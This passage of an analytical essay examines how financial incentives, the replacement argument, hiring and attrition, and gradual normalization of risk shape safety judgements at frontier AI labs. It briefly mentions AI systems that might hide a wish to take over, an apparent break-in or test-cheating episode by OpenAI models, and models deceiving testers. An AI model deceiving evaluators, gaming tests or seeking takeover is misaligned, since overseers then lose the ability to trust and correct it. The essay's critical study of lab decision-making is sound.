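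Those judgements are also closer to the ones in the lawsuit experiments, where people disagreed about what was fair after reading the same facts. There is some evidence that owning shares can shift a person's values. Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave people across England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Investing in stocks moved their views to the right on questions such as merit, what people deserve and personal responsibility. An employee whose shares have made her rich might come to feel that she and her company have earned the right to make large decisions. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it at a lab.

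Money can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In the experiment with advisers, pay didn't clearly affect private estimates, but it did affect the advice. Only 17 percent of the advisers who hoped the client would give them more work endorsed the client's valuation of the company, compared with about half of the other advisers. The rest of those hoping for more work suggested changes, most of which pushed the price further in the client's favour. A safety researcher who still believes that a model is dangerous might likewise soften her report because she doesn't want to be responsible for sinking the share price. She would not be rationalizing, because she would know that she was softening it.

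Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would remove the financial motive that shares give them to judge a release acceptable, but it would do less about the bias that comes from belonging to the company. Evaluators who work for someone else would avoid more of that bias, unless they come to want jobs at the lab, as Karpf expects they will.

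## Is "someone worse would build it" a reason or an excuse?

An employee who owned no shares could still think she ought to stay because a less careful company would take the lead if hers dropped out. Many other justifications at the labs depend on this replacement argument. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic, doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) currently justify the risk to humanity's survival. He thinks the only viable case for trying to build it is that someone else might do so anyway.

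People in older industries have made the same argument. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes how Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016. He told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling, other Western countries would step in with far fewer scruples. The paper also quotes Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who thought the company would have replaced him if he had refused to go along with its fraud. Fastow said this didn't excuse him, just as it wouldn't excuse a murderer that someone else would have done the killing.

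Lab employees who say they are reducing the risk need a claim like Johnson's, because one like Fastow's would at most mean that they do no extra harm.

### When does the argument work?

Suppose a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance if a rival lab leads the race to build the most powerful AI, and a 15 percent chance if our lab leads. Suppose also that taking part raises our chance of leading from zero to 10 percent. Without us, the risk is 20 percent. With us, it is 19.5 percent, because there is a one in ten chance of facing the 15 percent risk and a nine in ten chance of facing the 20 percent risk. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that reduction of half a percentage point would save 40 million lives in expectation.

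But our lab is also another competitor, so rivals may test less and release sooner. If this adds one percentage point to the risk no matter which lab leads, the total comes to 20.5 percent, and the world would have been safer at the original 20 percent without us. In this example, taking part does net harm if the faster race adds more than half a point, so even a small effect on the speed of the race could cancel the whole benefit.

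More generally, taking part reduces the risk only if *p* × (*r* − *o*) is greater than *s*. Here *p* is the increase in our chance of leading, *r* is the risk if a rival leads, *o* is the risk if our lab leads, and *s* is the risk we add by speeding up the race. Changing the first three numbers gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Risk if a rival leads | Risk if we lead | Increase in our chance of leading | Risk removed, ignoring the faster race |
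|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 15% | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| The rival is much more dangerous | 40% | 15% | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| The rival is nearly as careful as we are | 16% | 15% | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| We hardly affect who leads | 20% | 15% | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| We are less careful than the rival | 20% | 21% | 10 points | −0.1 points |

Whom we displace also matters. If we take half of our 10 points from a lab that is just as careful as ours, we remove only a quarter of a point.

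### Which numbers are easiest to bend?

A lab's effect on the speed of the race is probably the hardest number to know, because nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic or OpenAI. Carlsmith tried to imagine the current situation without Anthropic and felt worse about it, but he warned that this exercise can mislead, partly because it also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Suppose the staff of the lab in our example would otherwise have worked for the rivals and reduced the rivals' risk from 20 to 19 percent. Founding the lab would then have raised the risk from 19 to 19.5 percent, even if it didn't speed up the race at all.

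The gap in risk between an engineer's own lab and its rivals is probably the easiest number to distort. She sees her colleagues being careful every day, but she hears about rivals mainly through their public failures and the stories of people who left them. If she puts her own lab's risk of catastrophe at 14 percent instead of 15, and the rival's at 21 percent instead of 20, the gap grows from five points to seven and the benefit she sees in taking part rises by 40 percent. No safety test can distinguish a 14 percent risk from a 15 percent one, so she is unlikely to discover the error.

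She should also be suspicious if she thinks her lab strongly affects who leads but hardly affects how fast the field moves. A lab improves its chance of leading by building better models, and those models also give rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei has admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

An employee's decision to take a job raises the same question on a smaller scale. If 5,000 employees contribute equally to removing half a percentage point of risk, each saves 8,000 lives in expectation. But if she turned the job down, the lab would probably hire someone almost as good, so her contribution might be a tenth of that. The same discount applies to her share of any harm the lab does, and she can't fairly apply it to the harm without also applying it to the good.

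Carlsmith thinks an employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever her employer is doing, good or bad, but that particular jobs can have the opposite effect. He therefore thinks his own work at Anthropic can be right even if the company isn't good for the world overall. This is a reasonable defence of a safety researcher, but a much weaker one of someone who makes the models more capable.

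### Mice, money and other people

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else might do the harm anyway. Falk and Szech started much of this research with *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which they offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were healthy but of no use for research, and laboratories normally gas such animals, so the experiment saved some of them. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9 percent of people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse for €10. The share was 75.9 percent in a market, where buyers and sellers bargained over money and a mouse died if they struck a deal.

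Falk suggested in a press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that people in large markets may excuse themselves by saying that someone else would trade if they didn't. The experiment described in the release is weak evidence for this. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that people in the market had ten rounds to give in, while people deciding alone chose only once. They ran a similar experiment with 666 students, who could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but doing so cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. When they varied the market and the number of rounds separately, they found that repetition, not the market, explained the worse behaviour.

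Falk, Neuber and Szech tested replaceability more directly, with 252 people. Of the 124 who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0 percent took €10 and let it die. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing the others' choices. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and one such choice killed all eight of the group's mice. In these groups, 58.6 percent chose to kill, and every mouse died.

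People's choices depended heavily on what they expected the others to do. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 17 people guessed nobody else in their group would choose to kill, and only one of them chose to kill. Someone who was sure that another member would kill could take the money without changing the outcome, so in a narrow sense the excuse was often correct. But Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 percent would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone, so the groups produced a result that hardly any of their members would have chosen.

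The same thing happened when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, 72.1 percent kept the money, and once one person had kept it, almost nobody after them gave it up. If lab employees behave similarly, the first company to release a dangerous kind of model may make it much easier for the others to follow.

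About 18 percent of the people who were certain that the mice would die anyway still refused the money. They may have thought killing was wrong whatever the others did, as Fastow evidently thought fraud was. An engineer with this view could accept every number in the replacement argument and still decline the job.

### Do people exaggerate how bad others are?

In the mouse experiment, most participants thought too well of the others in their group. Given how people actually chose, the chance that all seven other members would refuse to kill was about 0.2 percent, but around three-quarters of participants put it above 3.5 percent. If the replacement argument were mainly an excuse, we would expect people to think too badly of those who might replace them.

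Preliminary results in *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) suggest that hearing the excuse "someone else might do it" can make other people seem slightly worse. The researchers asked 2,369 Germans to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but caused much lower emissions. Some choices had real consequences, because the researchers paid out the €25 or funded a cut in emissions. On average, people thought 53 percent would choose the flight, but only 35 percent did. When told that someone else might take the flight instead, people were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose it themselves, and their estimate of how many others would choose it rose by 3.7 points.

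Neither experiment shows whether AI staff are wrong about their rivals. Participants guessed about anonymous strangers, whereas an engineer comparing labs has a career, friends and perhaps a fortune at one of them.

### Can a clear norm block the excuse?

The excuse may work less well when a social norm clearly condemns the act. The 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reported that people were more likely to act selfishly when someone else could take their place, except where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The final version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) said only that the data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

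Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that a norm did little to prevent harmful trades when someone else could make them. In their experiment, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, any trader could supply everyone, so a trader who refused could not prevent a sale. In that market, 83 percent of people attempted trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. Only 16 and 32 percent did so in two other markets, where refusing could prevent trades. The result was the same when Ziegler and colleagues grouped together people with typical moral preferences, so a few unscrupulous traders didn't cause it.

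Yet people considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so being replaceable changed what they did much more than what they thought was proper. This counts against the idea that replaceability leads people to believe sincerely that their conduct is right, at least within an hour or two in a laboratory. Someone who makes the same choice every working day for five years may feel more need to make her beliefs fit it.

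There is no settled norm against working at a frontier lab, so people deciding whether to take a job there should find the excuse easy to use. Norms against hiding a failed safety test are much clearer. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, an engineer who says that a rival would release the model anyway should be much less willing to say that a rival would have faked the safety test results anyway.

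### The deepfake developers

Some AI developers were using a version of the argument well before the current race. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, studied people who build free software for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a technologist who has written about the study, lists four arguments the developers used to deny responsibility for how others used their work. One was that the technology was inevitable. The others appealed to openness, users' freedom to run software for any purpose, and the idea that technology is just a tool.

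Developers of free software don't usually own shares that depend on its success, so people evidently claim that a technology is inevitable even when they don't stand to get rich from it. But inevitability is a weaker defence than the one lab employees usually give.

### Every lab can't be the most careful

Carlsmith said he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. One participant in an online discussion of AI companies found it worrying that people at so many companies believe theirs would use power better than whichever company replaced it. They can't all be right that theirs is the most responsible. The hospital doctors who thought drug companies influenced only their colleagues couldn't all be right either.

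Suppose four labs are equally careful, so the risk is the same whichever one leads. Each adds 0.2 points of risk by speeding up the race, but its staff believe they remove 0.5 points by being more careful than the others. Staff at each lab therefore think they are reducing the risk by 0.3 points overall, when the four labs together have increased it by 0.8.

More than one lab can have a good case that someone worse would otherwise build it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the first lab leads, 18 percent if the second does and 25 percent if the third does. Staff at the second lab would be wrong to call it the most responsible, but right that the world is safer if it beats the third. Staff at the third lab could believe just as sincerely that their lab is the most responsible and that the world is safer if it beats a rival, but they would be wrong about both.

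An engineer who believes her lab is the safest should trust that belief less when she learns that engineers at other labs are equally confident about theirs. If there are four labs and her confidence is her only evidence, the chance that she is right is one in four. Stronger evidence would be something that people at the other labs would also accept, such as how often each lab has delayed a release after a bad test result. Her impression that her colleagues are thoughtful doesn't help much, because engineers at the other labs presumably have thoughtful colleagues too.

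Public statements by staff only partly fit this picture. Two OpenAI researchers who signed the July letter criticized the race and didn't claim that their own company ought to win it. Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on slowing down together, Axios reports. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Staff who feel this way may still think OpenAI is better than its rivals, but finding out would take a survey of employees, who could be asked at every lab to rank all the labs for safety, including their own.

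### How accurate is the fear of rivals and China?

After Amodei called for slower development in September, the chief executives of two rival labs, Altman and Musk, agreed with him, which is some evidence of what they would do. Such statements are easy to make, and each man could be hoping that the others will slow down first. But an employee who says that the other American labs would never slow down now has to explain why their leaders say they want to.

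China is harder for American lab employees to judge. American labs and policymakers fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down on its own, according to Axios, and Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. This is good evidence that Chinese developers are capable. But the replacement argument depends on whether they would be more careless and whether they would keep going if the United States offered a deal, and this is much weaker evidence on both points.

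An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese labs may learn partly from what American labs release. They might still overtake a leader that had stopped. An engineer who assumes that China would keep its present pace while America stood still is making an assumption that favours her employer. Assuming that China would stop too is equally convenient for people who want a slowdown.

### The race is real

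The competition that employees cite is real. Several well-funded companies are building similar systems, and if one stopped, most of the danger would remain. In the original example, the risk is 20 percent without the lab and 19.5 percent with it. Even if the lab speeds up development enough to raise the risk to 20.5 percent, its participation changes the total by only half a percentage point.

An agreement to slow down together could matter much more. If it would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, raising the chance of an agreement by five percentage points would remove half a percentage point of risk, as much as our lab's whole contribution in the original example. The chance to help bring about an agreement could justify staying at a lab with real influence on governments. But the effect on an agreement could also count against the lab, if its success makes governments less willing to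 restrain an industry on which so much wealth depends. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to the story of AI's success, according to Axios.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all the labs slowed down but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each lab would prefer to race even if the others slowed down. But if the labs' leaders mean what they say, they would rather slow down as long as the others do too. That problem is easier to solve, because each lab mainly needs a way to check that the others are keeping their word.

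Some people think a lab should do what it would want every lab to do. If everyone in the mouse experiment had followed that rule, all the mice would have lived, but one person in a group of eight could ignore it and kill them all. Carlsmith likewise says of AI that the rule gives good guidance only when the other competitors reason similarly, and some have indicated that they would go ahead whatever anyone else did.

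The July letter's request for government help with pacing is also some evidence of good faith, because someone who uses the race only as an excuse has little reason to want it to end. Holzmann (2026), in a doctoral thesis, found that making consumers feel replaceable lowered support for a carbon price by five percentage points, though only when the revenue went into the general state budget. So people who feel replaceable don't automatically support rules that would bind everyone. Lab staff who support such rules are acting as they should if they believe what they say about competition. They gave up little by signing, though, and support for a rule that hurt their own lab more than its rivals would be stronger evidence.

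### Would any evidence lead to a stop?

In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky at what level of capability Anthropic would stop developing AI and call on other labs to do the same. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but he said he was speaking only for himself. He replied that no level of capability would decide the question by itself, and that he would see no good reason to pause, even with an extremely capable AI, if there were a strong case that it wasn't trying to take over the world.

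At the other extreme, he described an AI that could do unlimited harm if it wanted to and that showed concrete signs of wanting to. He said he would then want no part in building it and would turn to safety research. Here he didn't ask what rivals would do, so his answer does allow for stopping work on it.

If an AI fell between these extremes, so that it might be able to take over and might want to, Karnofsky thought the decision depended on what a pause would achieve. He would ask the company's policy team, and people with contacts at other labs, what would happen if the company announced that it was stopping because the work wasn't safe. The announcement might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or people might laugh at it and continue the race. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement and said he couldn't name in advance a test result that would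 settle it.

The question is sensible because a pause that changes nothing may only remove a careful company from the race. But most dangerous cases will probably fall into this uncertain middle. An AI that wanted to take over would have a reason to hide it, so concrete signs might come too late. People can also disagree about what counts as a sign. One engineer could see the break-in by OpenAI's models in July as a warning of much worse to come, while another could see it as cheating on a test.

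In the uncertain cases, labs that reason this way could also keep each other building. Suppose two labs would each stop if they expected the other to follow. Each predicts that the other would carry on, so neither stops. Both predictions come true, and staff at both labs conclude that they were right about their rival. More evidence that the models are dangerous wouldn't necessarily change this, because each lab is waiting for evidence that the other would stop too.

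A short pause could provide some evidence for or against the replacement argument. Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a leading lab can stop for a while without an international agreement. A lab could also make a conditional offer, such as to stop training larger models for three months if two named rivals did the same and let outsiders check. The lab would lose little if the rivals refused. Employees who say they would stop if others did could ask their company to make the offer, and a refusal from the rivals would give these employees better grounds for the replacement argument than they have now.

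## How do hiring and departures shape what a lab believes?

Engineers who reject the replacement argument can turn down a job at a lab, or quit. If most of them do, nearly everyone inside will accept the argument, even if the lab has never changed anyone's mind.

"The People Make the Place", a 1987 article by the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider, describes how an organization's staff become more alike over the years. People apply to organizations that seem to share their goals (attraction). The organization hires the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave sooner than the rest (attrition). Schneider thought that an organization's people largely create its culture, starting with the founders, whose goals influence who wants to join them. He also warned that an organization whose staff have become alike may adapt badly when circumstances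 change, because too few of them see things differently.

Schneider used "selection" only for the employer's choice of whom to hire. The word is more useful for the combined effect of all three steps, as opposed to persuasion, which changes people's minds.

### Who takes a job that seems wrong?

The economist Florian Schneider, with Brun and Weber, tested the attraction step in a laboratory (*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, 2024). They first had 240 people in Zurich play a game in which lying about the roll of a die earned them more money, but could cost another player money and reduce a donation to UNICEF. Sixty-six lied for gain. Everyone then spent 15 rounds in a small labour market, where six people competed for jobs by naming the lowest wage they would accept. The job was to give a stranger honest advice in some markets and false advice in others. The false advice would probably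 cost the stranger money and mean that one fewer child's malaria treatment was paid for.

Almost everyone wanted the honest job. When the job was dishonest, people who had lied in the game applied 91 percent of the time and the others 62 percent, and more than a fifth of the others never applied. The liars found work in 76 percent of rounds, compared with 50 percent for everyone else. Because so many people stayed away, the dishonest job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the honest job, which paid about 2.9 francs.

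In a second experiment, with 354 people, refusing the dishonest job could no longer prevent harm by leaving it unfilled, because a computer did any job that nobody wanted. Workers had to send Americans a false statement about gun deaths and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. They could also pay 0.20 francs of their own to move less money, which the computer never did, so a person who cared only about the outcome had a good reason to take the job. People who hadn't lied in the opening game still took it in only 44 percent of rounds, compared with 65 percent for those who had lied. One participant gave up substantial earnings and left, knowing that this would not change the donations.

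Some people evidently won't do work they think is wrong, even if a worse replacement will do it. If AI engineers are similar, the labs will be short of people who aren't persuaded by the replacement argument. They may also be short of people who would have behaved well in the job. Across all the jobs where workers could pay to do some extra good, people who hadn't lied paid 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for people who had.

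People who took the harmful job still paid to limit the damage about a third of the time, twice as often as workers in a beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues didn't expect this. They suggest that the higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people wanted to repair their self-image. A lab engineer who volunteers for extra safety work might have similar motives, but that wouldn't make the work less useful.

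The experiments are a better guide to engineers who already think working at a frontier lab is wrong than to those who don't. Nearly all the participants would have agreed that giving false advice is wrong, but many engineers think that building AI carefully is admirable, and a lab with a safety mission may attract unusually conscientious people. If public opinion turns against AI, more engineers may come to think the work is wrong, and labs would then have to recruit from people who object to it less.

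People also sort themselves into jobs by how they feel about danger. In another experimental labour market, which the economist Jeffrey Carpenter helped design, risky firms had to pay more to attract workers. This pay gap shrank when workers could move between firms, because those who minded risk least took the risky jobs. Such sorting probably matters less in AI, because avoiding a lab makes an engineer personally almost no safer.

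### How the worried share can shrink

Suppose a lab has 100 employees and 40 of them are worried about catastrophic risk. Each year 30 percent of the worried employees leave, along with 10 percent of the others, and the lab hires nobody. After one year, 28 worried employees and 54 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 40 percent to 34 percent. After three years there are about 14 worried employees and 44 others, and the share has fallen to 24 percent even though nobody has changed their mind.

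Now suppose that the lab also hires enough people to double in size every year, while the old and new employees leave at the same rates as before. The result depends mostly on whom it hires:

| Worried share of new hires | Worried share of staff after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring | 34% | 29% | 24% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% | 21% | 19% |
| 40% | 38% | 37% | 36% |
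| 60% | 49% | 53% | 55% |

If the recruits are as worried as the original staff were, the share of worried staff hardly falls, even though worried people are still leaving three times as fast as the others. If 60 percent of the recruits are worried, the share ends up higher than it was at the start. At a company growing this quickly, hiring affects the share more than resignations do.

The number of worried people can also rise while their share falls. In the row where 20 percent of recruits are worried, the number of worried employees rises from 40 to about 149 over three years, but the lab has grown to 800 people by then. An outsider who counted signatures on open letters would correctly conclude that concern was spreading, while an employee who had been there from the start would correctly say that hardly anyone at lunch talks about it any more.

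### OpenAI

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who doubts that most lab employees take extinction seriously, has said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. He said that those who care a lot and do join often become very stressed, which is a large part of why they leave. By his account, most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and he thought the circumstances were complicated.

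One reader replied that this still amounts to filtering out people with strong views on safety. The reader has a point, since a company that discourages worried applicants and sidelines worried staff will end up with fewer of both, even if nobody planned it. An unplanned filter may be harder to remove because there is no hiring policy to change.

In 2022, before OpenAI's fastest growth, Jacob Hilton, who worked there, wrote that only a minority of employees would give preventing extinction as their top reason for joining. Considerably more, Hilton thought, would mention reducing some kind of risk or another principle in the company's charter. Hilton estimated that about 100 researchers worked on making AI more capable and about 30 on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. These were an employee's impressions, and Sam Altman had reviewed a draft. In March 2026, after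 leaving OpenAI, Hilton added a warning that many of the claims were no longer true of the company.

Hilton also said that some employees started to care about extinction after they joined. Persuasion inside a lab can therefore make people more worried, which is easy to overlook when worried employees who leave get most of the attention.

OpenAI then roughly doubled in size every year. It grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would have been only about 7 percent of the staff LinkedIn listed in July 2026, so what OpenAI's staff believe now depends overwhelmingly on who it has hired since.

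The best-known departures came in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said nobody had coordinated the departures and people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. His count covers one kind of specialist, and he was already a critic of OpenAI, but a loss of nearly half within months is much faster than the 30 percent a year in the example above.

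Fourteen resignations barely change the average opinion in a company of that size, but they could have a larger effect on the people who stay. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company "is shaped by what the majority thinks", and by people's incentives. If the ten most worried people on a team of 30 resign, a colleague who used to be in the middle becomes one of the most worried people left, and she hears fewer arguments on her side. She may start to doubt her own view or resign too, and either could make other worried colleagues more likely to do the same.

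### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but they did not take all of its safety researchers with them. Hilton pointed out that, of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team when the founders left, four were still there in 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. However, people who cared about safety also worked in other parts of OpenAI, including engineering, and some of them left with the founders.

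Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Its members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Benjamin Schneider's model would predict this pattern, since founders who fear AI would attract others who fear it.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), Ivan Vendrov describes being recruited at about this time. He recalls leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI until a co-founder of Anthropic took him aside after lunch. Vendrov remarked that the government wouldn't do anything about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that this was wrong, and that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. A recruiter also asked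 him if he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had.

Vendrov wrote this from memory and warns that it was one junior employee's experience. His account suggests that a lab may start persuading people before it hires them. If the conversation did change his mind about governments, a survey on his first day at work would have been too late to detect the change.

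Anthropic has since grown even faster than OpenAI. Pasricha found that it had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by late that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the company's share filing, which lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Even if all 940 had stayed, more than four-fifths of the staff would have joined within the previous 21 months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

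Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to maintain its concern for safety as it grew. But some newer employees share that concern. On the day the July letter came out, 533 people from Anthropic signed it. Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023, so at least 233 of the signatories must have joined later.

### The question about the share price

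Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated. The interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the share price. According to Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and would rather do good while building a business that lasts.

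That seems a sensible answer, but it is hard to know what interviewers should conclude from it. Someone who cares only about money can easily say that the mission comes first, especially now that the question is public. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private interview coaching. The question may therefore screen out honest people with mixed motives and let through well-prepared people with worse ones. Asking it could still help by making applicants aware that the company might stop, so a few who want only the shares may not apply.

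The question also covers only one situation in which mission and money conflict, where Anthropic's leaders decide to stop. It leaves out the situation where an employee thinks they should stop and they carry on. A candidate could be willing to lose her shares and still trust the leaders so completely that she would never challenge them. A lab would have to ask about the second situation to learn whether its recruits would object to a bad decision, and Anthropic may do so elsewhere in the interview.

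### How many people leave?

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, compared how well the labs keep their staff in 2025. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and give the share who were still there two years later. If people left at a steady rate, this is what the figures would mean for each year:

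| Company | Still there after two years | Leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

We can't tell from these rates whether the worried employees left faster than the others, which is what matters for selection. The rates also describe people hired before most of the recent growth. Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026) put voluntary departures at Anthropic at 1 percent, an unconfirmed figure. A very low rate would be plausible in the months before a listing, when leaving meant giving up unvested shares. If the figure is right, departures have recently done almost nothing to change what Anthropic's staff believe, and any change came from hiring or persuasion.

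Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than from Anthropic to OpenAI, and nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. They may have moved for better pay or because they liked Anthropic's models. But if those worried about safety were the most likely to move, Anthropic's staff would have become more worried on average and its rivals' staff less so, while the number of worried people in the industry stayed the same. This could help safety, because worried researchers may get more done when they work together, but it would also leave the other labs with fewer people to object to a risky release.

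### Worried people who agree with the lab

Selection sometimes removes worried people, but it can also gather people who think both that the danger is great and that their own lab should carry on.

Imagine 1,000 engineers who could work at a lab with a safety mission. Four hundred are worried about catastrophe. Half of these think a careful lab should build advanced AI before a careless one does, and the other half think nobody should build it. The remaining 600 aren't worried. Suppose 10 percent of the worried supporters join because the mission appeals to them, along with 1 percent of the worried opponents and 3 percent of the unworried. The lab gets 20 worried supporters, 2 worried opponents and 18 people who aren't worried.

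Now 55 percent of the lab's staff are worried, compared with 40 percent of the profession. Yet 20 of the lab's 22 worried employees think it should continue, while worried engineers in general are evenly split. A survey of the lab would match the weak form of the prediction, even though nobody had rationalized anything after joining. Some of the supporters may have rationalized beforehand, as Sykes and Matza's delinquents did, but the survey couldn't show that either.

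An engineer at this lab might well be reassured that twenty-two people around her understand the danger and nearly all of them have concluded that the work is right. But most people who concluded otherwise never applied, so their agreement is very little evidence that the conclusion is true. She would learn more by asking worried engineers who had turned the lab down.

### Telling selection from persuasion

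Persuasion is a serious rival explanation, especially at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reports that Amodei spends up to 40% of his working time on the company's culture. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), he leads his staff through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Since he spends so much time on this, Amodei is presumably more hopeful than Gao about changing what employees believe.

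Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations. Suppose a lab surveys its 100 employees in January and finds that 40 are worried. During the year 20 people leave, 10 of them worried, and 80 people join, 20 of them worried. If nobody changed their mind, 50 of the 160 employees would be worried in December, or 31 percent. But only 42 are worried in the December survey, or 26 percent. If the 20 worried recruits are still worried, eight of the original employees must have stopped worrying. Of the 14-point fall, about 9 points came from hiring and departures and 5 from people changing their minds. Two anonymous surveys would show only the total fall.

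The lab would need to survey recruits about their views before they start, ideally when they apply, and again each year and when they leave. Florian Schneider and colleagues could identify selection in their experiments because they measured people's honesty before offering them work. Employees might not answer frankly if their employer could read the replies, so an outside organization should hold the names and publish only the totals.

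Even this would not show that the lab had changed anyone's mind, because people everywhere revise their views of AI as the models improve. A fair comparison group would be people who turned down an offer from the lab. If both groups were equally worried at the time of the offer, and three years later the recruits were much calmer while the others were as worried as before, working at the lab would be a likely cause. Some of that difference might still come from what recruits learned inside, such as how well the safety measures work. The researchers could check by showing the same information to those who declined and seeing whether they became calmer too.

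## Does the standard of "safe enough" move as models improve?

A lab's standard of "safe enough" could shift a little with every release, even if its staff stayed the same. Ashforth and Anand called this kind of gradual change incrementalism.

Diane Vaughan described how standards shifted in this way at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket and hot gas escaped. The records convinced Vaughan that managers had followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them. Many people had assumed that the managers knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule.

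### From anomaly to baseline

Gas was never supposed to damage the rings under the original design. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. In tests, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed, so they judged the damage tolerable. After that they expected some damage, and compared each new case with earlier ones instead of with the design. In 1985 gas burned through a main ring and damaged the backup behind it. The engineers concluded that the main ring had never sealed properly and that a leak test had missed this. They changed the test, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

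Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each decision followed the official procedure, was supported by an analysis and looked reasonable compared with the one before. On the night before the last launch, engineers warned that the rings might fail in the cold. But after so many accepted anomalies, they struggled to show why this flight was different, and their managers overruled them.

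Suppose a lab accepts a model that deceives its testers in 2 percent of trials, and with each new release accepts a rate one-fifth higher than the last. By the eighth new release, it accepts 8.6 percent, though nobody approved a large increase at any step. A fixed limit of 3 percent would have stopped the third new release, which had a rate of about 3.5 percent.

If labs drift in this way, they will probably loosen their thresholds as models approach them, and treat incidents as lessons instead of reasons to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for dangerous models since 2023, so outsiders can check how those rules have changed.

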